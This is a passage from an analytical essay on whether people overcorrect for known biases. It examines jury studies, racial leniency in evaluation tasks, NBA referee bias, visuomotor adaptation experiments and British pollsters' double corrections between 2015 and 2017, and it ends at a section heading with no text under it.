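Sandberg and colleagues treat the last row as a success because fewer jurors convicted than with the instruction alone. The statistical support is weak. The difference is significant only in a one-tailed test (p = .049), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a test across all four groups found no significant difference (p = .371).

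Counting fewer convictions as better is also a problem, because the stated aim was to bring the conviction rate close to that of jurors who had never read about the earlier conviction, and the rate fell 6.3 points below it. If the percentages in the table were exact, the earlier conviction would have raised the rate by 1.2 points and the instruction with its four additions would have lowered it by 7.5, leaving jurors further from the baseline than if nobody had objected. Sandberg and colleagues don't report a test of the 6.3-point shortfall, but the numbers of jurors imply a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The 1.2-point bias is just as uncertain. The true bias toward guilt could be more than ten points, in which case the four additions may have corrected too little.

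### Whether careful thinkers overshoot

The wiretap experiment makes it plausible that some careful jurors overcorrect when they think the evidence is worthless. It does not show that careful thinkers generally do, because the overcorrection appeared in only one kind of juror, after one of the two exclusion rulings. Sommers and Kassin had predicted that careful jurors would sometimes overcorrect, which makes the result more credible than if they had noticed the pattern afterwards, but they describe it only as "signs of" overcorrection.

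Mock jurors overshot when they estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty, and that estimate can change without changing a verdict. A juror who will convict only when she is 90% sure votes to acquit whether she puts the chance of guilt at 60% or 50%. Real jurors also deliberate, and one who has overcorrected may have to persuade eleven others who have not corrected enough.

The researchers also did not randomly assign people to be careful thinkers. People who enjoy effortful thinking may differ from others in education or knowledge of courts, and either could affect how they treat an unreliable wiretap. The second speech experiment avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to read carefully or not. Its result points the same way, since careful readers seemed to overshoot, but the experiment was very small.

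The lower estimates of guilt may come from an inference about the prosecution's case rather than from a correction. A juror who learns that the prosecution relied on an unreliable recording might reasonably wonder why it needed to, and conclude that the rest of its case is weak. The defence lawyer in Sandberg and colleagues' trial made this argument about the old conviction. Jurors in a control group never see the prosecution present bad evidence, so they have no reason to make this inference. Careful thinkers are probably the most likely to make it, and they would then give lower estimates of guilt than the control group without having misjudged how strongly the recording had swayed them.

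A new experiment could separate the two explanations by having the prosecution introduce the recording in one version and a witness mention it unprompted, to the prosecutor's visible annoyance, in another. If careful jurors' conviction rate fell below the baseline in both versions, overcorrection would be the better explanation. If it fell only when the prosecution had chosen to use the recording, they were probably judging the prosecution. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.3-point gap in conviction rates, as in Sandberg and colleagues' second study, researchers would need roughly 950 careful jurors in each group.

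## Evaluators and referees who know about racial bias

Evaluators who favour Black applicants over equally qualified White ones may be overcorrecting for racial prejudice. But as with the jurors' low estimates of guilt, other explanations are possible. Basketball referees make a useful comparison because researchers measured their racial bias before and after it became national news.

### A lower bar for Black applicants

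Axt, Ebersole and Nosek (2016) asked people to choose members of a hypothetical academic honour society and found that participants applied a lower standard to Black applicants than to White ones. The researchers called this bias "unintentional, robust, and replicable". In 2017, Axt reported the same bias among 618 education professionals who did the task, about three quarters of whom were White.

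*The Judgment Bias Task* (Axt, Nguyen and Nosek, 2018) describes a later version of the task. Participants see 64 applicants for a second each, then accept or reject them one at a time, aiming to accept about half. Each application has a photograph, two grade averages, a rating for recommendation letters and an interview score. The researchers rescale each of the four qualifications to a maximum of four points. Half of the applicants total 14 points and half total 13. For example, an applicant with averages of 3.5 and 3.7, good letters (3) and an interview score of 70 out of 100 (2.8) totals 13. The difference is hard to spot, so people make mistakes, and the researchers can check whether the mistakes favour one group.

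Researchers use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell better applicants from weaker ones from how lenient they are. The measure of leniency is the criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. *H* is the share of better applicants that a participant accepts, *F* is the share of weaker ones, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a participant accepts 70% of the better Black applicants and 40% of the weaker ones, but 60% of the better White applicants and 30% of the weaker ones. The criterion is then −0.14 for Black applicants and +0.14 for White applicants, and a lower criterion means more leniency. The participant is equally good at telling better from weaker applicants in both groups, since *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) is 0.78 for each.

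If everyone should face the same bar, this participant is biased towards Black applicants by ten percentage points. But her choices don't show what bias she started with. She might have started five points against Black applicants and added fifteen, or started with no bias and added ten as a precaution. Both would be overcorrections. She might also have started ten points in their favour and made no correction.

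People's reports of their own intentions help a little. In the 2018 experiments, which were about attractiveness and group membership, not race, participants also reported how they had wanted to treat each group and how they thought they had treated it. Some who wanted to be fair, and believed they had been, were still biased. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* describes the same pattern in this type of task. If it also holds for race, as the word "unintentional" implies, a deliberate policy of favouring Black applicants can't explain all of the bias towards them. Overcorrection still could, because someone who adds too much to cancel a suspected prejudice also wants to treat everyone equally and believes she has.

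When Axt and Lai asked people not to favour a particular group, the request changed how biased their decisions were, but not how noisy. But an evaluator who hears only that race might affect her decisions has good reason to expect prejudice against Black people. Axt and Lai cite an experiment in which car dealers offered White actors bigger discounts than Black actors, though all the actors were trained to follow the same script and bargained for the same model. If the evaluator is already too lenient towards Black applicants, correcting for the prejudice she expects will make her even more lenient.

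### Softer criticism of Black writers

Harber (1998), in *Feedback to Minorities*, asked White undergraduates to comment on essays they believed a Black or a White fellow student had written. They were less critical when they thought the writer was Black. The textbook publisher Macmillan Learning reports that some comments to the supposedly White writer were very harsh, including one from a student who said the work made them want to "lay my head down on the table and cry", and that nobody criticised the same essay so severely when they thought the writer was Black.

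Harber compared how students treated a Black writer and a White writer, but had no baseline group that didn't know the writer's race. We therefore can't tell from the result whether students were too gentle with the Black writer or too harsh with the White one.

Harber later found a similar pattern among 113 White teachers in two American school districts. He warned that this favourable bias might hurt Black and Latino pupils by depriving them of criticism they could learn from, according to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*. The feedback may also be less warm than it looks. In *The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2019), White undergraduates gave a supposedly Black writer more open praise for a poor essay, but the style of their language did not match what they said.

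### Other reasons for leniency

Evaluators may simply prefer Black applicants or want more of them to succeed. Education Week (2017) noted that the educators in Axt's study might have been thinking about the need to bring more diverse students into honours classes.

People's stated attitudes predict whom they favour. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), a joint study by researchers who disagreed about implicit prejudice, tested 2,114 White Americans on several laboratory measures of discrimination. Their self-reported racial attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in their behaviour. Indirect measures, which are designed to capture attitudes without asking about them, explained only about 2.5% more. This makes preference a serious possible explanation for favouring Black applicants, but the finding concerns differences between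 people. If everyone added ten points for Black applicants, attitudes could still predict who favoured them most without explaining why everyone added the ten points.

The same study contains some evidence that people restrain their prejudice. The indirect measures predicted behaviour somewhat better among people with weaker executive function (the ability to override impulses) and among those less motivated to control prejudice. That would make sense if other people were correcting for their first reactions, but it doesn't show that they overcorrected.

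A wish to appear fair could also produce leniency. In *The positive feedback bias as a response to out-group unfriendliness*, 66 White undergraduate women gave spoken feedback on a poor essay to a Black or White person who posed as its author. Those who faced an unfriendly Black author gave an especially high proportion of positive comments. Low expectations of Black writers can't easily explain why unfriendliness affected the praise, since the essay was the same either way. The women may have been trying to calm an awkward meeting, or to avoid seeming prejudiced. The study had about 16 women in each of its four conditions, so the result needs a larger replication.

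Evaluators may also be making allowances for unequal opportunity. Axt and Lai point out that minority applicants are more likely to have attended poorly funded schools, which can lower their test scores. An evaluator who knows this may see the same grades as a greater achievement when the applicant is Black. Her bar for Black applicants is then lower by the task's standard, but it may not be lower by her own. However, she cannot tell from a photograph which school an applicant attended.

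Evaluators can draw other conclusions from race. PsyPost's *Study finds white evaluators favor black applicants when assessing diversity statements* describes experiments in which White evaluators thought Black applicants were more committed to diversity. The evaluators were assessing that commitment, and they could hold this belief without correcting for anything.

Axt himself suggested a different explanation to Education Week. Educators may have compared Black applicants with what they expected of Black students, and White applicants with what they expected of White students. If they expected less of Black students, the same grades would look more impressive from a Black applicant. Harber offered a similar explanation for the softer feedback. If this explanation is right, a negative stereotype produces the leniency directly, and the evaluator isn't correcting for the stereotype.

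If people report their intentions honestly, the unintended tilt is evidence against a deliberate preference. It could still come from overcorrection, lower expectations or a preference that people don't notice in themselves. It could also come from a wish to appear fair, since somebody with that wish would probably tell a researcher that she had been fair.

The tilt also varies with the setting. In *To Which Domains Does the Pro-Black Bias in Social Judgment Apply?* (2020), Antoine-Portinari and Andreychik adapted the task to criminal sentencing and found no evidence of racial bias. In a randomised study at UK medical schools, *Does candidate race influence simulated patient ratings in standardised assessments*, people playing patients rated students' communication and professional skills. They scored a Black student lower than a White one when both performed at a failing level, but higher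 when both were borderline, with a median difference of one mark out of eight in each case. A fixed allowance for every Black student would not produce this pattern. It could arise if people make allowances only when a performance is ambiguous, but that would need a separate test.

Mental load might help to identify a correction. If evaluators are deliberately offsetting a prejudice, the tilt should shrink under load or turn against Black applicants. A preference, or a habit of expecting less, should mostly survive. (Some language models show a similar tilt when they compare job candidates, but a human's preference or embarrassment is not a ready explanation for it.)

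### Basketball referees before and after 2007

National Basketball Association (NBA) referees have a fraction of a second to decide whether contact is a foul. In *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, Price and Wolfers found that players received more fouls from crews of the opposite race than from crews of their own. In May 2007 the finding reached the front page of the *New York Times* and television sports programmes, and LeBron James and Kobe Bryant commented on it.

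Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, then compared the seasons before and after the publicity. Black and White players tend to have different roles on court, so a difference in their foul rates is not by itself evidence of prejudice. The researchers therefore measured how that difference changed with the race of the three referees. In the four seasons before the publicity, White players averaged 5.13 fouls per 48 minutes with no White referees and 4.67 with three, a drop of 0.46. The drop for Black players was 0.17. In the next four seasons, the drops were almost equal, at 0.09 for White players and 0.08 for Black players.

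The main estimates adjust for the individual players and referees, home advantage, and whether a player started the game. The years refer to the start of each season, and the ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Seasons | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from an opposite-race crew | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 | 0.182 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 2003–2006 | 0.230 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
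| 2007–2010 | −0.0002 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

A bias of 0.230 is about 5% of an average player's fouls, or one extra foul in just over four full games of playing time. The bias continued after the original study's data ended, so it was probably not a statistical fluke, and it was not fading on its own. After the publicity, the estimate was almost exactly zero.

Pope and colleagues conclude that the bias completely disappeared, but their data also fit a remaining bias of 0.17 or an overcorrection of the same size. The change from before to after was significant only at the 10% level, though a separate test using yearly estimates found a significant shift in 2007.

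### Why there was no visible overshoot

The honour-society evaluators had at most a general idea that people may be prejudiced, whereas the referees could read a measurement of their profession's bias. It is hard to see how a referee could use that figure to decide how much to correct, because it was an average over many referees and nobody can call 0.18 fewer fouls per 48 minutes by making a fixed adjustment to each decision. Referees may instead have paid more attention to the contact and less to the player. This would work more like the habit-breaking training of Forscher and colleagues than like subtracting points from a friend's essay.

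The NBA's reviews of referees' calls might also have prevented an overshoot, because reviewers would point it out if a referee started excusing obvious fouls. However, the league already monitored referees constantly and gave them feedback during the years when Price and Wolfers found the bias. If reviewers missed an error of about 0.2 fouls for more than a decade, they could easily have missed an equally large error in the other direction.

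The small size of the bias matters more. In the first speech experiment, the correction was about one and a half times the original gap. If referees had overcorrected by the same proportion, their bias would have gone from 0.23 to about −0.12, which is well inside the range for the later seasons. So the referee data are good evidence against a large overcorrection, but not against one proportional to the original bias. As with the mock jurors, the average could also hide overcorrection by some referees.

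All this assumes that the referees were responding to the study. NBA administrators told Pope and colleagues that the league had not discussed the study with the referees or changed their training or incentives because of it. The referees almost certainly saw the coverage, but Pope and colleagues did not measure whether they had read about the study or believed it. *Study indicates racial bias in NBA refereeing* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2007) reported that the league questioned the research, although independent experts called it sound. A referee who trusted the league would have seen nothing to correct, but he might still have watched himself more carefully because he knew the public was looking for bias.

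Turnover among referees doesn't seem to explain the result. Of the 66 referees who worked at least 100 games in 2003–2006, 55 did so again in 2007–2010. The eleven who left or cut back had been no more biased than the others, and the twelve newcomers were no less biased than their colleagues. The share of games with mixed-race crews fell slightly after 2007.

But average fouls also fell in those years, from 4.43 to 4.17 per 48 minutes, for both Black and White players under every racial mix of referees. A general drop of 6% would reduce a bias of 0.23 only to about 0.22, but whatever caused it might also have made foul calls more consistent. In 2007 the police also arrested the referee Tim Donaghy for betting on games, including some he had refereed, as Freakonomics recounts. The scandal gave referees another reason to be careful, and the before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect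 from that of the publicity about race.

Players may also have changed their behaviour. In 2014, Pope and colleagues favoured a change in the referees' decisions as the explanation, but the published version, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), also lists adjustments by players among the possible mechanisms. A player who had read that opposite-race crews would call more fouls on him could have defended more cautiously in front of them. His foul count would then fall even if the referees were as biased as before.

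## Reaching for a target when the distortion is known exactly

The referees had only an average figure for their bias, but researchers who study movement can tell people exactly how much to correct. In a visuomotor rotation task, a person steers a cursor on a screen by moving a hand, and a computer rotates the cursor's path by a fixed angle from the hand's path. If the rotation is 45° anticlockwise and the hand moves towards twelve o'clock, the cursor heads for half past ten. To hit a target at twelve o'clock, the person has to aim for half past one.

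The bias is 45° on every movement, and anyone can see whether the cursor hit the target. If people overcorrected only because they misjudged the size of a bias, people who knew the angle and how to cancel it should hit the target and keep hitting it.

### Accurate at first, then worse with practice

In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) randomly assigned 18 people to two groups. Participants turned a wrist to steer a cursor to one of eight circles, which were spaced 45° apart and always visible. After some practice with a normal cursor, one group made two movements with the cursor's direction rotated and missed by about 45°. The researchers then told them about the rotation and instructed them to aim for the next circle clockwise from the target. The other group faced the same rotation without a strategy.

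The strategy immediately reduced errors to nearly zero. But as people kept using it, the cursor began to land past the target, closer and closer to the circle they were aiming for. This phase lasted somewhat more than 80 movements, judging by a later paper's comparison of the two experiments. In interviews afterwards, everyone in the group said they were frustrated at getting worse, and nobody could say what was going wrong.

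Mazzoni and Krakauer plot the drift without stating its final size, but they report two tests of its cause. They first told people to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target while the rotation was still on. People missed by an average of 19° instead of 45°, as if something had already cancelled the other 26°. The researchers then switched the rotation off and told people so. Their first movements missed by 18.5° in the opposite direction, and the error took a long time to fade. The strategy alone did not cause this aftereffect. When the same people aimed at the neighbouring circle without any rotation, they returned to normal within one movement.

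Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, reanalysed the data and found that people's movements changed direction by 47.8° when they were told to stop using the strategy. They had therefore still been aiming about 45° away from the target, as instructed, and had not started to aim too far on purpose. If they missed by roughly 19° just after they stopped, the cursor must have been landing nearly 30° past the target just before.

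### How two corrections add up

Mazzoni and Krakauer propose that the brain uses the movement it is about to make to predict where the cursor will go. When someone aims at the neighbouring circle, their brain predicts that the cursor will arrive there, but it arrives at the target. The person has succeeded at the task, but the prediction was wrong by 45°, and an unconscious process reduces that error by turning the next movement slightly further clockwise. The hand then moves in a direction that is the sum of the deliberate aim and the unconscious adaptation, and the cursor lands 45° anticlockwise of that direction.

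| Deliberate aim | Unconscious adaptation | Direction of the hand | Cursor lands past the target by | Gap between aim and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0° | 45° | 0° | 45° |
| 45° | 5° | 50° | 5° | 40° |
| 45° | 10° | 55° | 10° | 35° |
| 45° | 15° | 60° | 15° | 30° |

The last two columns show why the drift doesn't immediately stop on its own. As the cursor moves away from the target, it gets closer to where the person is aiming, so the gap that drives the unconscious process shrinks while the error the person cares about grows.

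The strategy is the right size for the original bias in every row. But after 15° of adaptation, only 30° of bias remains, so a person who still aims 45° away overcorrects by 15°. They know the size of the rotation but not how much of it they have already corrected. Some British pollsters also corrected twice for one bias, between 2015 and 2017.

Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, turned this explanation into a mathematical model. If *u* is the unconscious adaptation in degrees and the person can see the circle they are aiming for, then from one movement to the next it changes roughly as follows:

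*u*(next) = *A* × *u* + *B* × (45 − *u*)

*A* is the share of the adaptation that people retain, and *B* is the share of the remaining gap that they correct on each movement. Taylor and Ivry's best estimates, from their own experiment, were 0.991 for *A* and 0.012 for *B*. With those values, someone who stuck to the 45° strategy would land 5° past the target after about 10 movements, 10° past it after about 23, and 15° past it after about 41. The drift would level off near 26°, where the adaptation lost on each movement equals the adaptation gained. If none were lost (*A* = 1), the drift would continue until the cursor landed on the neighbouring circle, 45° from the target.

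Researchers think a part of the brain called the cerebellum computes these prediction errors. Taylor, Klemfuss and Ivry (2010), in *An Explicit Strategy Prevails When the Cerebellum Fails to Compute Movement Errors*, gave patients with cerebellar degeneration a strategy for cancelling a distortion. The patients used it easily and drifted very little, so their deliberate correction was about the right size when the unconscious one was impaired.

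### What longer practice changed

Taylor and Ivry ran a similar experiment with 30 people, who each made 320 movements under the rotation, nearly four times as many as in the 2006 experiment. Participants slid a hand across a table under a mirror that hid it, and saw the cursor only at the end of each movement. The researchers divided them into three groups of ten. The first group always saw the neighbouring circles, the second saw them vanish as the hand began to move, and the third had to aim 45° clockwise with no circle to guide them.

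| Neighbouring circles | Largest drift | Error at the end | Aftereffect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8° | 0.3° | 19.2° |
| Vanished during the movement | 10.0° | 5.9° | 10.4° |
| Not shown | 3.2° | 1.0° | 6.8° |

The first group drifted as in the earlier experiment, with the largest error after about 64 movements, and then recovered. By the end, their average error was close to zero. But when the researchers switched the rotation off and asked them to aim straight at the target, they missed by 19.2°, so the unconscious adaptation remained. They must have been compensating for it by aiming less far from the target. If the two corrections add together, their deliberate correction had shrunk from 45° to about 26°.

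Taylor and Ivry did not measure where people were aiming, so that figure is inferred. A few participants did say afterwards that they had started aiming between the target and the neighbouring circle, or straight at the target. Two of the ten people in the first group changed abruptly and the other eight more gradually.

The recovery could also have happened because people stopped treating the task as reaching and began to treat it like using a computer mouse, where nobody expects the cursor to be in the same place as the hand. In that case, the unconscious adaptation should have stopped growing when the drift peaked, and the aftereffect should have been no larger than the peak drift. The aftereffect was clearly larger in the first and third groups, which favours Taylor and Ivry's account.

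Longer practice did not help everyone. The second group was still landing 5.9° past the target after 320 movements, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .04). Taylor and Ivry suggest that people change their strategy once their errors exceed what they are willing to tolerate. Perhaps the second group was willing to tolerate a drift of 10°.

The third group hardly drifted, so an exact strategy does not always lead to a large overshoot. Taylor and Ivry think that without a circle to aim at, people were less certain where they had aimed, which weakened the prediction error. Adaptation faded at a similar rate in all three groups once the rotation was off, which counts against another explanation they considered, that the third group adapted more slowly. If it had, its adaptation should also have faded more slowly.

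People in the first group could recover without understanding any of this. They could see that the cursor was landing too far clockwise and aim a little less far clockwise until it landed on the target. Mock jurors have no such signal, because nobody shows them the verdict they would have reached without the inadmissible evidence.

### Whether the sum is exact

Albert and colleagues question the idea that the unconscious process is unaffected by the strategy. In several other experiments, they found that people who relied more on deliberate aiming adapted less unconsciously. They explain that the two processes compete because both respond to the distance between the cursor and the target, so a good strategy leaves less error to drive unconscious adaptation.

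This can't fully explain the 2006 experiment. The strategy reduced the distance between cursor and target to zero, so people would not have drifted if that distance alone had driven the unconscious process. Albert and colleagues propose that two errors drove it, one measured from the circle people were aiming at and one from the target they were trying to hit. In their account, only the first error mattered initially. As the cursor drifted past the target, the second error grew and counteracted the first.

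Their proposal would explain a puzzling difference in the original results. During the first 24 movements, people with the strategy adapted about as fast as people without it, but their initial aftereffect was smaller, 18.5° against 25.4°. The original explanation gives no obvious reason for this. Krakauer co-wrote both papers, so he has helped to revise his own account. But Albert and colleagues built the new model to fit existing results, and they say its assumptions need further experiments. Under either account, a strategy that would cancel the rotation by itself overcorrects once unconscious adaptation is added.

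Chen and Taylor (2026) test the sum most directly in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation*. They had 58 people practise with a 45° rotation for 200 movements, then measured the two corrections separately. They estimated the deliberate correction by comparing movements made with whatever strategy people had learned and movements made without any strategy, and the unconscious correction from the aftereffect at the end. One group also reported where they were aiming before each movement.

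| Average correction | Group that reported its aim | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 26.2° | 23.2° |
| Unconscious | 13.2° | 13.5° |
| Sum of the two | 39.3° | 36.6° |
| Total, measured directly | 43.8° | 44.0° |

In both groups, the deliberate and unconscious corrections added up to less than the total, by 4.4° and 7.3°, and neither shortfall looks like chance. However, people with larger deliberate corrections tended to have smaller unconscious ones, as they would if both contributed to the same total. Chen and Taylor call this partial additivity. They suggest the gap could come from imprecise measurement, an unmeasured process, or a more complicated interaction between the two corrections. Part of the unconscious adaptation also fades within about a minute, so some may have faded before the researchers could measure it.

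These people cancelled the rotation to within about a degree, although their average deliberate correction was only around 25°. They had learned by practice to correct for the rest. The people in the 2006 experiment had better information about the rotation itself, which led them to aim too far.

Relying on the unconscious process alone would not work either. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people for five consecutive days to see whether this process would eventually replace deliberate aiming, but it levelled off before it did. Someone who stopped aiming to one side of the target would therefore undercorrect, even after days of practice.

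### From cursors to judgements

Steering a cursor is very different from judging a person or a piece of evidence. The rotation is a single angle that stays the same from one movement to the next, whereas an insult or a photograph may sway one judgement but not another. The unconscious process in these experiments is also part of how people control movement. The experiments give no reason to think that a similar process offsets racial prejudice or dislike of a speaker, so they can't explain why careful readers or jurors seemed to overshoot.

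The same arithmetic applies whenever two corrections address the same bias and whoever makes one doesn't allow for the other. Suppose a university finds that a grader marks essays three points too harshly, and adds three points to all his marks. But the grader has heard about the finding and has quietly begun to add two points himself. His students now receive two points too many, even though the university measured his harshness correctly. The university would have to measure his marks again, after he changed them, to learn that it should add only one point.

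## British pollsters between 2015 and 2017

Before the 2017 general election, many British polling companies may have corrected twice for the same bias, as the university and its grader did, though in the pollsters' case the same company often made both corrections.

The pollsters wanted to correct the error they had made in the election of May 2015. On average, their final polls put the Conservatives, the main party of the right, and Labour, the main party of the left, level on 34%, and none of them had the Conservatives more than a point ahead. The Conservatives won a majority in Parliament, with 37.8% of the vote in Great Britain to Labour's 31.2%, a lead of 6.6 points.

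The polling industry commissioned an independent inquiry the next day. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, used raw data from nine companies and considered eight possible causes. They concluded that the main cause was unrepresentative samples. The companies had interviewed too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives, and their statistical adjustments had barely reduced the imbalance. Voters who changed their minds at the last moment could account for at most about one point of the error, and Labour supporters who said they would vote but stayed at home accounted for very little.

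Rivers and Wells reviewed the polls of one company, YouGov, in *Polling Error in the 2015 UK General Election*. YouGov similarly concluded that its samples had contained too many people who were very interested in politics, particularly among the young.

### How pollsters weight a sample

Pollsters use demographic weighting to make a sample resemble the population. If people under 25 make up 10% of adults but only 5% of a sample, the pollster counts each of them twice. This works if the young people who answer polls vote like the young people who don't. If those who answer are more interested in politics than others their age, counting them twice increases the sample's bias toward people interested in politics.

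A second adjustment, turnout weighting, is necessary because about a third of eligible voters don't vote. Sturgis and Jennings (2017), writing two days before the 2017 election, describe two ways of doing it. A pollster can ask people how likely they are to vote, on a scale from 1 to 10, and give less weight to those who answer with lower numbers. But people predict this poorly and tend to overstate their chances of voting. The pollster can instead use data from an earlier election to estimate how turnout varies with characteristics such as age and class. This assumes that the pattern hasn't changed much since then, which nobody can check until after the vote.

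Sturgis and his fellow inquiry members had found that turnout weighting explained little of the error in the 2015 polls. They still recommended that companies review it, because the companies relied heavily on people's own estimates of how likely they were to vote and had no good basis for converting those answers into probabilities. The advice was reasonable, but it encouraged pollsters to change something that had contributed little to the error.

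### Two repairs for the same error

A week before the 2017 vote, *The pollsters' experimental election* (Wells, 2017) divided the industry's responses into two broad kinds. Some companies had tried to improve their samples by including more people with little interest in politics. Others had changed their turnout models to assume that young people would vote at the same low rate as in 2015. Because young people leaned towards Labour, this reduced Labour's share in those companies' polls.

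Either repair can work alone. Imagine an electorate of 100 younger and 100 older people. Forty of the younger people vote, 30 for Labour and 10 for the Conservatives. Eighty of the older people vote, 24 for Labour and 56 for the Conservatives. The Conservatives win by 55% to 45%.

Suppose a polling company reaches only people who vote, and weights its sample so that half of it is young and half old, like the population. Younger people are a third of those who vote, so the poll gives them too much influence and puts Labour ahead. The company could fix this by interviewing the right number of non-voters and excluding them from the calculation when they say they won't vote. It could also keep its poor sample and give each younger person half the weight, since younger people are half as likely to vote.

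| Method | Labour | Conservative | Conservative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original poll | 52.5% | 47.5% | −5 |
| Better sample | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| Original sample, younger people count half | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| Better sample, younger people count half | 39% | 61% | +22 |
| Actual result | 45% | 55% | +10 |

Either correction alone gives exactly the right answer, but using both overshoots by 12 points, because the better sample already contains the right number of younger voters and the company then removes half of them.

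A polling company can avoid overcorrecting by setting a target for each group's share of the vote and adjusting the sample only as far as necessary to reach it. If a new sample already meets the target, it needs no adjustment. Sturgis and Jennings suspected that some of the more aggressive methods instead relied, in effect, on wrong estimates of people's chances of voting to offset the excess of likely voters in the sample. That can only work while the sample has the same excess.

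### Testing a repair on the election that went wrong

The polling company ComRes changed its turnout model. It used local figures to estimate how turnout varied with age and social class, then weighted its polls accordingly. When it applied this model to its final poll of 2015 and changed nothing else, the poll showed a Conservative lead of five points, close to the actual 6.6. ComRes concluded that the critical factor was turnout, not sampling, according to an account of members' methods that the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies, published during the 2017 campaign.

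The inquiry had concluded the opposite, and ComRes's test could not show which was right. In the invented election, counting each younger person as half a person also reproduces the result exactly, even though the company's real problem is its sample. Many different adjustments can reproduce a single past result. ComRes found the same pattern in its other polls from the 2015 campaign, but those polls were not independent tests if they had the same sampling problem.

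Testing a model on older elections would have been more informative. The polls of 2005 and 2010 were fairly accurate, according to the House of Lords' *The politics of polling* (2018), so a model that had found a lasting fault in the polls should not have made those polls much less accurate.

Another pollster, Opinium, ran a similar test and was more cautious about it. Its *Differential turnout between polls and the election* compares the people in its final 2015 poll with estimates of who voted. In the poll, 64% of people aged 18 to 24 said they were likely to vote and named a party, but only about 43% of that age group voted. The gap was about half as large for people aged 65 to 74, with 88% in the poll and 78% voting. When Opinium used narrower age bands and corrected for turnout, the Conservatives' lead in its figures grew from 35–34 to 37–32.

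Opinium pointed out that it is easy to tweak a poll after an election until it matches the result. It denied doing this, but still called using such corrections in future elections "potentially problematic". The corrections relied on the assumption that differences in turnout between groups would be the same in 2015 as in 2010. Most people had expected overall turnout to rise, perhaps to 70%, but it barely rose. The assumption would have improved the 2015 poll, but Opinium could only know that afterwards.

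Ipsos MORI began weighting its samples by newspaper readership and education, and at the same time introduced a stricter test of who was likely to vote. It believed that the readership weights and the turnout test would each have made its 2015 poll more accurate. If a company tests each change separately against the same error, each can look useful even though together they overcorrect.

### The polls of 2017

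Prime Minister Theresa May called an early election for 8 June 2017. The Conservatives began the campaign far ahead, but their lead shrank. The final polls gave them an average lead of about eight points, which suggested a comfortable majority. They won the vote by about 2.5 points and lost their majority.

John Curtice, president of the British Polling Council, asked in The Conversation whether the companies' adjustments had gone too far. In the unweighted data from the final polls, the Conservatives led by an average of one point, which was closer to the result than the published lead of eight.

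But a fairer baseline than the unweighted data would keep the demographic weights and remove only the turnout adjustment. As Curtice noted, raw samples usually contain too few young people and too few people in working-class jobs. At least one company had also deliberately interviewed extra people in some parts of Britain. No pollster would publish unweighted figures as an estimate of the vote, and they may have come close to the result partly because different errors cancelled out.

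Sturgis and Jennings calculated this baseline for eleven polls published in the last weeks of the campaign. They also kept the weights for how people had voted before. The House of Lords report gives figures for two companies' final predictions.

| Polls | Conservative lead before turnout adjustment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven late-campaign polls | 5 | 10 |
| Ipsos MORI, final | 0 | 8 |
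| ICM, final | 6 | 12 |

The average is hard to compare with the result, because interviewing for the eleven polls ended between 14 May and 4 June, while Labour was still gaining. The size of the turnout adjustment is more useful, as it added about 4.5 points to the Conservative lead before rounding, compared with less than one point in 2015. If it added as much to the final polls, their average lead without it would have been about 3.5 points, only a point too high.

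Ipsos MORI's turnout adjustment was an overcorrection by itself, turning a 2.5-point error in Labour's favour into a 5.5-point error in the Conservatives' favour. ICM's figures were already 3.5 points too favourable to the Conservatives before its turnout adjustment, which made the error larger. That adjustment therefore counts as part of an overcorrection only when combined with ICM's other changes since 2015. ICM had also begun weighting by interest in politics and had changed how it treated people who wouldn't say how they would vote. If they also wouldn't say how they had voted at the previous election, ICM assumed they were 20% more likely to vote Conservative and 20% less likely to vote Labour.

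Sturgis and Jennings say turnout weighting had become so influential because many companies were using stronger adjustments and because younger and older voters differed more than before in which party they supported. Giving young people less weight lowers Labour's estimated share more when more of them support Labour. Even a company that kept its 2015 turnout weights would therefore have raised the Conservative lead by more in 2017.

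### Whether the voters changed or the samples did

The day after the vote, the American forecaster Nate Silver called the election "a case of an overcorrection", in a passage that appears in Political Wire's *U.K. Turnout Models Ignored Surge In Youth Vote* (2017). He thought the pollsters had weighted their raw samples well enough, but that some of their turnout models had then missed a surge of young Labour voters. The House of Lords report similarly attributes the error to models that assumed the same turnout as in 2015, and says that people under 50 were more likely to vote in 2017 and considerably more likely to vote Labour.

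If that is right, the turnout models might have worked in an election more like 2015. But researchers disagree about whether turnout surged among the youngest voters. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, found no surge, while other researchers have found a marked rise. Polling companies could also have made errors without any change in turnout, if they improved their samples and then used turnout weights suited to the old ones.

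The Independent's *A year ago, the opinion polls fooled us* (2018) favours this second explanation. Drawing on a later analysis by Anthony Wells of YouGov, it says the companies had largely fixed their samples by 2017 and would have been roughly right if they had stopped there. The figures without turnout adjustments support this, since they seem to have been close to the result. But Sturgis and Jennings noticed just before the election that far too many people in the samples still said they would vote, which suggested the samples were still unrepresentative in at least that respect. Even with too many voters, the samples could still have had about the right balance between the parties.

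Researchers could tell these explanations apart by recalculating each company's final poll with each age group's actual 2017 turnout. If the Conservative lead fell close to the election result, the company had mainly misjudged turnout. If the lead stayed too large, the error would be in the sample or another adjustment.

### The companies that came closer

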